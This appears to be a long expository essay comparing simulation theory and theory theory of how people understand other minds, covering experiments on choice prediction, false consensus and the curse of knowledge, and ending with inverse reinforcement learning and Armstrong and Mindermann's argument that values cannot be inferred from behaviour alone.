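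In a maze, both methods give much the same answer, since most people are good at finding short routes, but with the cafés they can differ. An interpreter who enjoys walking might go to the far café eight times in ten when she prefers its coffee, and six times in ten when she likes both equally. If she uses her own planning as the model, the probability that the woman prefers the far café is only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. An interpreter who uses the theory assumes that the woman is nearly rational, as Dennett's interpreter would, while one who uses her own planning assumes that the woman is like herself. Baker and colleagues proposed testing which method people use by measuring how they plan their own routes and checking whether this predicts how they interpret someone else's.

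### A shared world as the default

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) argues that people understand others' actions by using their own planning system in reverse. He points to experiments in which watching someone else move interferes with a person's own movements, especially when the observed movement is aimed at a visible goal. This suggests that planning and understanding actions use the same brain resources. It is weaker evidence that people work out others' beliefs and preferences this way, since the brain could use shared machinery for movement and a theory for the rest.

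Gordon proposes that when an interpreter uses her own planning system to understand someone else, she keeps her own beliefs and desires as a default and watches for signs that they don't fit the other person. Setting them all aside would waste most of what she knows, but without any adjustment she could understand only people who agreed with her about everything. Gordon compares this method to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the one before and the computer records only what has changed.

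By default, then, the interpreter treats her facts and values as holding for everyone. If a woman steps aside to avoid a puddle, the interpreter explains this by saying there was a puddle in the path. She treats the puddle as a plain fact that either of them could act on, without marking it as her own belief or the woman's. Gordon calls this agent-neutral coding. Unlike in Goldman's account, the interpreter doesn't transfer a belief of her own to the woman. She credits the woman with knowing about the puddle unless she does something to block that default.

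An interpreter assumes by default that the other person is responding to the same facts she is, and she has to adjust her simulation when that assumption fails. If a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into a puddle, she makes sense of this by leaving the puddle out of her simulation of him. Gordon calls this decoupling, and interpreters use it to represent ignorance. To represent a false belief, an interpreter must also add a fact that she doesn't believe herself. Suppose a woman hides her treasure and somebody moves it while she is away. A thief who saw the move will plan to go to the new place. To predict where the owner will go, he has to decouple the fact that the treasure has moved and add the "as if" fact that it is still where she left it.

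To understand someone else, an interpreter often only needs to imagine being in their position. A bear charging at a hiker is less threatening to someone watching from a distant ridge, but she can understand why he runs by considering the bear from where he stands, without thinking about his psychology. Gordon extends this to social positions, such as waiter and diner, and to emotions. If a woman sees a rival for an award looking delighted beside a list of winners, she looks for something delightful. Her own name on the list would please her, but she considers the list from her rival's position and concludes that her rival has won.

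The account explains why it might be easier to credit people with knowledge than with belief. Gordon cites 2021 research by Phillips and colleagues indicating that some non-human primates and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, while nobody shows the reverse. A theory theorist could also explain this by saying that knowledge is the simpler concept and children acquire it first. Rebecca Saxe, a critic of simulation theory who worked on the maze experiments, told Gordon she agrees that people mostly explain actions by facts and by what is good, and mention mental states only as corrections. Gordon replies that a theory theorist must add this default as an extra assumption, whereas it follows if people interpret others with the same system they use to plan their own actions.

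Gordon's interpreter starts with something like the principle of charity and corrects it towards the principle of humanity. By default, she assumes that everyone knows what she takes to be true. In Grandy's example, she would therefore assume that Paul knows about the philosopher drinking a martini in the garden. Paul is indoors and can't see the garden, so she has to leave that fact out of the beliefs she attributes to him. She can then attribute to him an explicable mistake about the man in front of him.

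Her default also affects what she concludes about the cafés. She knows about the near one, so unless she has reason to think otherwise, she assumes the woman does too and arrives at 0.86. If she questions this and thinks there is an even chance that the woman had never noticed the café, whatever the woman's tastes, the figure falls to 0.61.

Gordon thinks the default worked well for most of human history, when people lived in small groups whose members largely agreed about what was dangerous or desirable. He accepts that understanding people from a distant culture may take extensive corrections. More generally, an interpreter may never discover that she needs to make a correction. If she watches one of the two men who carry their umbrellas on the same days, her predictions succeed whichever man it is, so nothing prompts her to replace her own view of the weather with his.

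### Does simulation turn into theory?

Dennett objected in 1987 that nobody can simulate a suspension bridge in a high wind without knowing a good deal about bridges. He thought simulating a person would likewise require knowledge about people, which would make simulation a way of using a theory. Goldman replied that some simulations, like the bridge's, do depend on knowledge of the thing simulated, but others use a process similar to the one being simulated. Someone who imagines being another person already has a mental process like that person's and only has to let it run.

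But this reply may not be enough if the theory can be tacit. On an account of tacit knowledge that Evans proposed and Davies developed, a person tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is responsible for all the judgements that the rule would explain. For example, a reader tacitly knows a rule about the letter *d* if one internal state, rather than a separate memory of each word, accounts for how she correctly pronounces the first letter of "dancer", "doctrine" and hundreds of other words.

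Heal shows what this implies by imagining a woman who could disconnect her heart for a moment, feed it the signals it would receive after three flights of stairs, and read off a pulse of 120. She could then predict other people's pulses. Each feature of her heart, such as its size or the strength of its muscle, would affect a whole group of her predictions, just as a law in a cardiology textbook would. On the Evans–Davies account, she therefore has a tacit theory of the heart simply because she has a heart she can test, and by the same reasoning Nadia has a tacit theory of Tom's mind because she has a mind.

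Davies tried to prevent this result by looking at what the interpreter imagines. If she imagines "I believe that it is raining" and moves to "I intend to take an umbrella", her reasoning is about mental states and could embody a psychological theory. If she just imagines that it is raining, her reasoning is about the weather. He and Stone later gave the example of Vincent, who knows that Yvonne believes both "A or B" and "not B". Vincent imagines that both are true, infers A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. The rule he uses to infer A belongs to logic, not psychology.

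Robins replies that Vincent has to keep track of more than this. If Yvonne means to visit the zoo when it is sunny, he needs to know whether she believes that it is sunny or only wants it to be. Robins concludes that Vincent's simulation must represent mental states after all. This is true of the information he starts from, but less clearly true of the simulation itself. People's own beliefs and desires affect their decisions differently without being labelled, and Davies thinks pretended beliefs and desires could do so too. Heal has a different worry about Davies's solution. Vincent starts with a thought about what Yvonne believes and ends with another, so someone looking for a tacit psychological theory can find it in the pattern that connects the two thoughts.

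Goldman, like Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, preferred to reject any account of tacit knowledge that had this consequence. Robins objects that they offer no better account, and that researchers rely on something like this one when they test which rules a person is using. But the heart example is a reason for doubt, because it would be odd to say that someone knows cardiology because she can take her own pulse.

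Heal solves the problem by no longer treating the dispute as one about mechanisms. She takes theory theory's central claim to be that thinking about a subject and thinking about someone's thoughts on it are separate abilities. If thinking about a doctor's thoughts is an extension of thinking about medicine, no definition of tacit knowledge could show that the two abilities are separate. Bill Wringe accepts that people who simulate one another also have a tacit theory, but thinks simulation could still be the deeper explanation. If people do simulate one another, they have a tacit theory because they simulate, but they could have a tacit theory without simulating anyone.

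Stich and Nichols define using a theory differently. For them, an interpreter uses a theory only if she stores the relevant information outside the system that makes her own decisions. Heal finds this strange, because someone who experimented on a spare mind would be using a theory, while someone who experimented on her only mind would not. Heal doubts that anything important in the philosophy of mind depends on the difference.

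How people interpret others depends partly on whether they predict them with the same system that makes their own decisions. Suppose that burglars broke into Nadia's house last year and she now calls the police at every creak. If she uses her own decision-making system to predict Tom's behaviour, she will start to expect him to call them too, though she has learned nothing new about him. If she uses a separate theory, or a second decision-making system that the burglary didn't affect, her expectations of Tom can stay the same. Psychologists can look for signs of this carryover in the mistakes people make about one another.

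## How accurate are people when they read others from their own case?

If people predict others by simulation, they should correctly predict irrational choices as well as sensible ones. Any quirk that makes a man choose oddly would normally affect the person simulating him too, even if she doesn't know about it. Stich and Nichols turned this into a test of simulation theory. If people regularly fail to predict choices that they would make themselves, they are probably relying on an incomplete theory of the mind.

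### Choices that nobody expects

In the first of Stich and Nichols's three examples, researchers asked people in a shopping mall to rate an array of nightgowns or pantyhose. The garments were identical, but people strongly preferred those on the right. Nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them, and few people who hear about the set-up expect position to matter.

The psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket and others took the one she handed them. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. The philosopher Stephen Stich asked large classes of undergraduates what they would do in each position, and almost none of them predicted the difference.

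In the third study, experimenters convinced people that they were unusually good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them the test results had been made up. Many still believed they had the talent. Most people expect such a belief to disappear once the evidence for it is discredited, and psychologists who deceived their participants had long relied on that happening when they explained the deception afterwards.

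The psychologist Paul Harris, who defends simulation theory, replied that the students had run their simulations on the wrong inputs. Someone who reads about the suicide-note experiment learns almost at once that the results were bogus. She never spends an hour believing in her talent, so she can't easily imagine being reluctant to give up that belief.

Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, called this a reasonable challenge. They gave a handful of students the two pieces of information separately, as Harris's argument suggested, and most still predicted wrongly. They also cited a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer based on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Bierbrauer's observers watched a word-for-word re-enactment in which one participant obeyed to the end, but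 they greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the participant's part.

Harris could answer that someone acting in a re-enactment knows that nobody is in pain and that she can stop whenever she likes. But as Stich and Nichols pointed out, pretended inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so if small differences are enough to spoil a simulation, it is hard to explain why people predict one another as well as they do.

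### A ticket, a mug and a row of nightgowns

A better test would let observers see what the participants saw. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996) first ran a version of Langer's experiment without its delay of several days. Thirty people each received a ticket for a $30 lottery, and half of them chose theirs from three. They spent about five minutes judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical, then named a price for selling the ticket back. Those given no choice asked for $1.60 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $6.29.

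The researchers then filmed an actor going through the same procedure. The two versions differed only in the first two minutes, when he either chose a ticket or was handed one. They showed one version to 38 people and the other to 39, and asked them to predict his price. Observers predicted an average of $7.82 when he had chosen and $9.37 when he hadn't. Some predictions were absurdly high, and without those above $15 the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same observers predicted his answers about grammar correctly 84 per cent of the time.

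Nichols and colleagues find it plausible that people predict others' judgements about grammar by simulation, since they can ask themselves whether a sentence sounds right. They argue that the observers did not predict the ticket prices this way. The observers came from the same population as the ticket holders and had seen everything that happened, so if they had been simulating, they should have predicted the gap in prices.

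Anton Kuehberger and colleagues then tried to reproduce the original effect in Austria and failed. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, suggested that Americans and Austrians might differ. They also argued that their case didn't depend on the effect being easy to reproduce, because their own ticket holders had shown it and their observers should have simulated whatever happened. That argument holds only if choosing a ticket caused the gap in prices. With 15 people in each group, a few who happened to want high prices could have produced the gap, and observers watching a film could not have simulated that chance difference.

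People usually want more money to part with something they own than they would give up to get it. This is called the endowment effect. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a class a mug with the university's logo and asked about half the students to imagine owning it and say at what price they would sell it. Everyone then received a mug and a real chance to sell it. In one group, students who had predicted they would sell for $3.73 on average then asked for $5.40, and those who hadn't made a prediction asked for $6.46.

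These students were predicting their own choices a few minutes ahead, so a difference between their minds and the seller's can't explain the error. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein later found a similar error when people predicted each other's choices. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would ask. Each side seems to have started from how much the object was worth to them.

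The nightgown result has turned out to support Harris's reply. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that people favour the right-hand object only in one particular spatial arrangement, and that others can predict this if they have enough information to imagine the situation properly. Harris's reply doesn't explain the mug result, since the students had examined a mug and had only to imagine that it was theirs.

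### Can people simulate only reasonable thoughts?

In *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability*, first published in 1996, Heal (2003) defended simulation with two replies. One is that an interpreter's beliefs can interfere with a simulation. Suppose an interpreter simulates a friend's decision about a job and concludes that he will turn it down. If she also believes that someone who knows him well expects him to accept, she may override her own result without noticing. Anger about something else may also affect the simulated decision.

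In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols accepted this and withdrew their claim that people's beliefs about psychology can't affect predictions they reach by simulation. They agreed in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a later reply to Heal, that this kind of test can't decide between the two theories. But nobody had suggested which stray belief or emotion could have misled the people in these experiments, and Heal herself doubted that there was one.

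Heal's other reply is that simulation covers only rational connections between thoughts. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, and choosing a lottery ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, so neither is a reason to ask a higher price. An interpreter who thinks about the situation therefore won't arrive at that price. Heal counts the shortcuts and analogies that people rely on under pressure as rational enough to simulate, so their thinking doesn't have to follow the rules of logic and statistics.

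Stich and Nichols objected that this standard can be adjusted to fit the results. They compared the mugs with a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was late and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who would be more upset, 96 per cent of participants said Mr. Tees. They are probably right, though both men missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it. It isn't clear why Mr. Tees's extra distress is more reasonable than an owner's attachment to a mug.

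People also seem able to predict some clear errors in other people's reasoning. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that observers were good at predicting this mistake.

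Whether people can predict an error therefore doesn't seem to depend on how irrational it is. It may depend more on whether imagining the situation tempts them to make the same error. Someone who reads Linda's description to predict other people's answers faces the same problem they do, and feels drawn to the wrong answer. But someone who imagines owning a mug may not become attached to it.

Stich and Nichols proposed a similar amendment to Heal's view. Some of the processes that produce real decisions may also run on pretended beliefs and desires, and only research can show which ones do. This version of simulation theory can account for any prediction error after psychologists find it, but so can theory theory, whose defenders can always say that people's theory of the mind was incomplete. To test between the two theories, Stich and Nichols suggested studying people with impaired decision-making.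 If some of them make bizarre choices themselves but predict other people's choices normally, they are probably not using the same system for both.

Whichever theory is true, an interpreter following the principle of humanity may share a weakness with the person she is interpreting and still fail to allow for it. Her similarity to him helps only with the parts of her own mind that she can reproduce in imagination or already knows about.

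### What the other person doesn't know

The errors about mugs and tickets arose because the predictor left something out. People also make errors by including too much, such as knowledge that the other person doesn't have. In a study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner that Davies discusses, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box. Three- and four-year-olds tend to point to the cupboard, as if he knew what they know.

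Adults are usually better at this, but their knowledge can still distort their judgements, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs and estimate how many a listener would recognise. They expected about half, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. A person tapping "Happy Birthday" hears the tune in her head and finds it hard to imagine the taps without it.

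Nicholas Epley and colleagues suggested in 2004 that people misjudge others because they start from their own point of view, adjust it a little at a time, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible, which is usually too early. In their experiments, people stayed closer to their own point of view under time pressure and moved further from it when accuracy earned them money. Gordon's interpreter, who keeps her own facts and values until something tells her to change them, would make the same kind of error.

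Young children sometimes make the opposite mistake. In experiments that Stich and Nichols described in 1992, Wimmer and colleagues showed two children a box containing only chocolate nuts and told them that one of the things in it was now in a bag. Four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag, but most denied that another child with the same information knew. In a simpler task, most three-year-olds denied that another child knew what was in a box, even though they had seen him look inside.

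Stich and Nichols first used these results as evidence against simulation, because a child who put herself in the other person's place should have assumed he had reached the same conclusion she had. Three years later they said the experiments had serious problems and gave them little weight.

Even if the curse of knowledge is common, it doesn't show that people predict others by simulating them. Someone who applies a theory instead still has to fill in what others believe. To predict who Stich would expect to take over if the president died, Nichols has to assume that Stich knows who the vice-president is and what the rules are. Stich and Nichols thought the only serious proposal was that people fill such gaps with their own beliefs. People can therefore overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, whether they simulate or apply a theory.

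### False consensus

People project their choices, as well as their knowledge, onto others. In 1931, Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in exams expected more cheating from other students. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House tested how general this pattern is.

In one study, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four stories. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. You say yes and explain why. He then tells you that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so the supermarket can use the film in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, and afterwards said what they would do themselves. The other stories offered a choice between writing a term paper alone or in a group, between paying a speeding fine or contesting it, and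 between supporting or opposing a cutback in the space programme.

| Choice | Students who made it | Average estimate by those students | Average estimate by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write the paper alone | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Support the cutback | 40% | 48% | 39% |

In every story, students who made a choice thought it more common than the other students did, by an average of 17 percentage points. Ross and colleagues noted that the effect is relative. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably thinks it less odd than other people do. People can also underestimate how many agree with them. Students who preferred to write alone put their share at 67 per cent, when it was 80.

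The students gave their estimates first, so some may have decided to sign because they thought most people would. In a second study, 80 students described themselves on various traits, fears, habits and expectations, and estimated how many college students were the same. Half described themselves first and half estimated first, and the order made no relevant difference. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category gave higher estimates of how common it was than students who didn't, though many of the differences were small.

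The students' own choices also affected how they explained other people's. When they rated the personalities of a typical person who would sign the release and one who would refuse, they drew stronger conclusions about the one whose choice differed from their own. A student who would sign seems to see signing as the obvious response and to look for an explanation only when someone refuses. This fits Gordon's suggestion that people explain actions by plain facts until they meet someone who doesn't respond to those facts as they would. The effect was clear in the stories about the supermarket and the term paper, but weaker in the other two.

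The basic false consensus finding has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological studies with large samples from many countries. Only 15 findings replicated by the usual statistical standard, and most effects were smaller than in the original studies. FORRT's page on *The "false consensus effect"*, part of an online record of replications, lists false consensus among the successes.

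### A sample of one

Ross and colleagues regarded this pattern as a bias. If people who would sign the release and people who wouldn't give different estimates of the same percentage, they can't all be right. But people can reason equally well and still disagree if they have different evidence, and each student had one piece of evidence the others lacked, her own choice. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes re-examined the data from Ross and colleagues and argued that the students were right to take their own choices into account. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, describe his argument and test its limits.

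Suppose a woman wants to estimate what share of a population would choose A rather than B. She has no idea, so she treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and her best estimate is the average, 1/2. She then discovers that she would choose A. If the true share is p, someone picked at random chooses A with probability p, so by Bayes's rule she should now weight each possible share in proportion to p. For example, a share of 80 per cent becomes four times as probable as a share of 20 per cent. Her new estimate is the weighted average:

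∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, a woman who would choose B should estimate 1/3. The two estimates differ by 33 percentage points, though neither person has made a mistake.

More generally, if k out of n people have chosen A, the best estimate from the same starting point is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Suppose the woman learns that 3 out of 10 other people chose A. Without her own choice, the estimate would be 4/12, or 0.33. If she would choose A too, the count becomes 4 out of 11 and the estimate rises to 5/13, or 0.38. If she would choose B, the estimate falls to 4/13, or 0.31. Her own choice still changes the estimate, but much less than it did when she knew nothing else.

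After someone has seen n other people choose between A and B, her estimate of the share who choose A should be 1 ÷ (n + 3) higher if she chose A herself than if she chose B. The average gap of 17 points in the four stories is roughly what this formula gives when n is 3. Stanford students surely knew more than that about one another in general, but few can have known how their friends would respond to a film crew outside a supermarket. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that they relied too much on their own case.

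### Do people still overdo it?

Krueger and Clement wanted a measure that would separate sound inference from bias. They asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and what percentage of adults would agree. The questionnaire's manual gave the true percentages, so Krueger and Clement could calculate how much too high or too low each estimate was.

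If a student gives her own answer the right weight when estimating how many others agree with a statement, her errors should on average be unrelated to that answer. If she gives it too much weight, her estimates will tend to be too high for the statements she agrees with and too low for the rest. Krueger and Clement found a small but reliable tendency of this kind. Across the 40 statements, the correlation between a student's answers and her errors averaged 0.16, where 0 would mean no bias. The correlation between her answers and her estimates was 0.35, so not all of her projection was excessive.

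Neither warnings nor feedback reduced the bias. The researchers told some students about it and asked them to allow for it, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both with a third group. Without bias, about half the students in each group would lean towards their own answers by chance. Instead, 67 per cent of those given no help did so, as did 70 per cent of those who were warned, 90 per cent of those who saw the true percentages, and 71 per cent of those who got both.

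Two further experiments gave participants information about others. In one, they saw another person's response. If both people come from the same population, each response should count equally, so a woman who would choose A and sees someone else choose B should go back to estimating that half of people would choose A. Participants gave their own response more weight. In the other experiment, they learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all responded in the same way. On Dawes's reasoning, a person's own response should then change the estimate by only 1/23, or about 4 percentage points, but Krueger and Clement still found a bias toward participants' own responses. They concluded that people don't reason statistically from themselves to others. They think people project automatically, and that this happens to resemble good reasoning because most people are in the majority on most questions.

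### When one's own case is a poor sample

Dawes's calculation assumes that the person making the estimate is a random draw from the population she is judging. Brown undergraduates are not a random draw from American adults, so their own answers should have been weaker evidence than the formula implies. They may have forgotten that they weren't typical and given their own answers the weight that a typical adult's would deserve.

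But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also overestimate agreement within groups they belong to. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014)* reports a preregistered study of 1,005 people in which liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much others in their own group agreed with them. The bias was strongest among conservatives and weakest among liberals. The original study had found that liberals underestimated agreement.

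A person who has reason to think she is unusual can allow for that in the calculation. Suppose Nadia, whose house was burgled last year, would call the police if she heard footsteps in the basement, and she wants to estimate how many people in her town would do the same. She thinks there is an even chance that the burglary has made her certain to call, whatever she would have done before, and an even chance that it hasn't changed her and she is a random draw from the town. She would certainly call in the first case but has only a 1 in 2 chance of calling in the second, so given that she would call, the first case is twice as probable as the second. In the first case she learns nothing about the town from her own response, and her estimate stays at 1/2. In the second it rises to 2/3. Weighting these estimates by 2/3 and 1/3 gives 5/9, or about 0.56, compared with the 0.67 she would get by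 simply treating herself as a random draw.

People seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, students gave too much weight to their own answers when they judged people in general or their own sex, but not when they judged the other sex. Projecting less avoids one kind of error, but an interpreter who stops using herself as a guide to people unlike her has to rely on what she thinks she knows about them, which may be a stereotype.

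### Autistic and non-autistic people

The best-known research on how people read very different minds concerns autism. For a long time, researchers looked for the difficulty only in autistic people. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a task like the one about Maxi to autistic children with an average IQ of 82, and only 20 per cent passed. Many psychologists concluded that autistic people lack a fully developed understanding of other minds.

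Goldman thought autistic people had trouble with simulation. He cited a story about an autistic young man whose mother, while baking, asked him to go out and get her some cloves. He came back with a bag of women's clothes. Goldman took this to show that the young man couldn't put himself in his mother's place well enough to see that she wouldn't want clothes just then. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols replied that he might simply have been doing as he was told, without thinking about what she wanted at all. Goldman, Stich and Nichols all assumed that if anyone failed to understand, it was the son.

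In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ so much. He called this the double empathy problem. If people use themselves as a model for others, such mutual misreading would be expected, since each group would be a poor model for the other. Milton's proposal also suggests that autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people, whereas if the difficulty lay only in autistic people, they should understand one another worst of all.

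Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested Milton's hypothesis in 2020 by having people pass a story along chains of eight. A researcher told the story to the first person, who told it to the second, and so on. Three chains were made up of autistic people, three of non-autistic people, and three of both in alternation. The mixed chains lost details faster than the others, while the autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones. The hypothesis predicts this result, but with only three chains of each kind, one or two poor storytellers could have affected it substantially.

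In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published a larger version with 311 participants. The mixed chains passed on as much as the others, so the study did not replicate the first one's central result. The autistic chains again did as well as the non-autistic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autistic people are generally poor at communicating. But people can retell a story accurately without working out what the teller believes or wants, so neither experiment directly measures how well autistic and non-autistic people read each other's minds.

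## What does each principle add when values are inferred from behaviour?

The researchers who studied mugs, lottery tickets and false consensus could measure how far people misjudged one another because they knew what the others had chosen. Nobody can check a person's values in that way. An interpreter may predict everything a man does and still be wrong about what he wants. She could predict when the two men who carry umbrellas on the same days will do so, for example, without knowing which of them hates getting wet.

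Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to build programs that act on human values. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a reward that someone has to specify. Few people could write down everything they care about, so researchers also use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. This closely resembles the inverse planning that psychologists tested with aliens in a maze. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine what someone values unless the interpreter also assumes something about how they plan or what they are likely to want.

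### Values, planning and behaviour

A reward function represents what someone values by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation, including those that never arise. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill at reasoning and every bias and lapse. If a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, then p(R) = π, and the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π.

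Suppose Leon smokes on workdays but not at weekends. On one decomposition, he values his health, but stress at work makes him give in to craving. On another, he thinks smoking is worth the risk, but he cares more about not smoking near his children, who are with him at weekends. The first explains his smoking by a weakness in his planner, and the second by his values.

Even an interpreter who knew Leon's planner would have some uncertainty about his values. Suppose she knows that he follows the noisy choice rule with β at 1, and sees him order tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee 27 per cent. She can work out that tea is worth about 1 unit more to him than coffee, since the natural logarithm of 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 1. But behaviour reveals only such differences, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so tea and coffee could be worth 1 and 0 to him,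 or 101 and 100. His rewards could also vary with the situation in ways that never affect his choices, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). If he gained 5 units whenever he entered a café and lost them again when he left, he would go to cafés as often as before.

How much an interpreter can learn depends on what she assumes about the planner. Suppose she watches a newcomer try the restaurants in a town. If she assumes only that he will do about as well in the long run as if he had known the best one from the start, she can discover which restaurant he likes best, but not how he ranks the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) establishes this limit for learners in general. If the newcomer follows the noisy choice rule instead, she can estimate roughly how much he likes each of the other restaurants from how often he visits it.

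An interpreter can learn how reliably people act on their values if she makes enough assumptions. She can't work out both their values and this reliability, β, from behaviour alone, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the predictions of the noisy choice rule unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that she can infer both for two competing players if she assumes a rule of this kind and fixes the overall scale of their values in advance. The players' choices must also be informative enough and not completely random.

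These methods rely on having the right choice rule, and a good fit doesn't show that the rule is right. If someone has some chance of taking every available action, some reward function will always make the noisy rule fit his behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward function may not be his own if he chooses by a different rule.

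Researchers can also assume a person's values and use behaviour to infer something else, such as beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work in which researchers assume that a serving player wants only to win the game. This helps them infer from his choices what he believes about his chances.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an interpreter could learn if she knew a person's policy perfectly but assumed nothing about his planner. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which they call trivial, is that a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

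If we ignore how strong Leon's preferences are, he could prefer to smoke always, never, only on workdays or only at weekends, and he could behave in any of these four ways. A planner assigns one way of behaving to each preference, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, possible planners. For each preference, 64 of them lead to what Leon actually does. An interpreter who starts by treating every combination of planner and preference as equally likely will therefore still give each preference a probability of 1 in 4 after watching him for years.

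Watching him in new places wouldn't help either, because the theorem holds even if the interpreter knows what he would do everywhere. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity about tea and coffee, which doesn't affect which drink a helpful program should bring him.

A program that acted on a guess about Leon's values could serve him very badly. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the program does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Whether the program bought Leon cigarettes, hid them or left him alone, he could have values that would make its choice a serious mistake.

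### Three strange explanations and a twin

When several theories fit the same facts, people often prefer the simplest, following the rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In a standard prior of this kind, each extra bit of program halves the probability. One might hope that such a prior would favour a sensible account of Leon, but three very strange ones are also simple:

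- He is indifferent. Every action has a reward of 0, and his planner makes him smoke on workdays and refrain at weekends whatever he values.
- He is greedy. He gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He is perverse. He gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

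Suppose the simplest decomposition of Leon's behaviour takes a million bits. Applying that decomposition's planner to its reward function gives his policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than a million bits. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three strange decompositions. If the added code for both steps takes 200 bits, each of the three is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest decomposition.

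Every sensible decomposition has a negated twin. We construct it by reversing the sign of every reward and replacing the planner with one that does, for any set of values, what the original would have done for the opposite values. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. Suppose the sensible account is that Leon values his health but gives in to craving under stress. In the negated account, he wants to ruin his health, generally does the opposite of what he wants, and acts on his wishes only when he is stressed. Reversing signs takes very little code, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

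The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition took a single character. In *New Work*, Lewis described a similar trick for stating a scientific theory briefly. We invent a predicate that applies only to things in worlds where the theory is true, then state the whole theory by saying that everything satisfies the predicate. Lewis ruled this out by requiring the basic vocabulary to refer to natural properties. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a reasonable language have short programs for a few operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this requirement.

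Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the measure includes running time as well as length, the indifferent account still scores well, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two accounts can score equally well if planners may read the code of a reward function. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three strange accounts, but not a mixture of them in which Leon is indifferent on workdays and greedy at weekends.

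### What the proofs leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any reasonable language, the three strange decompositions are close to the simplest and each decomposition has a twin of similar complexity. They also conjecture that a sensible decomposition is more complex than the strange ones, but they argue for this only informally.

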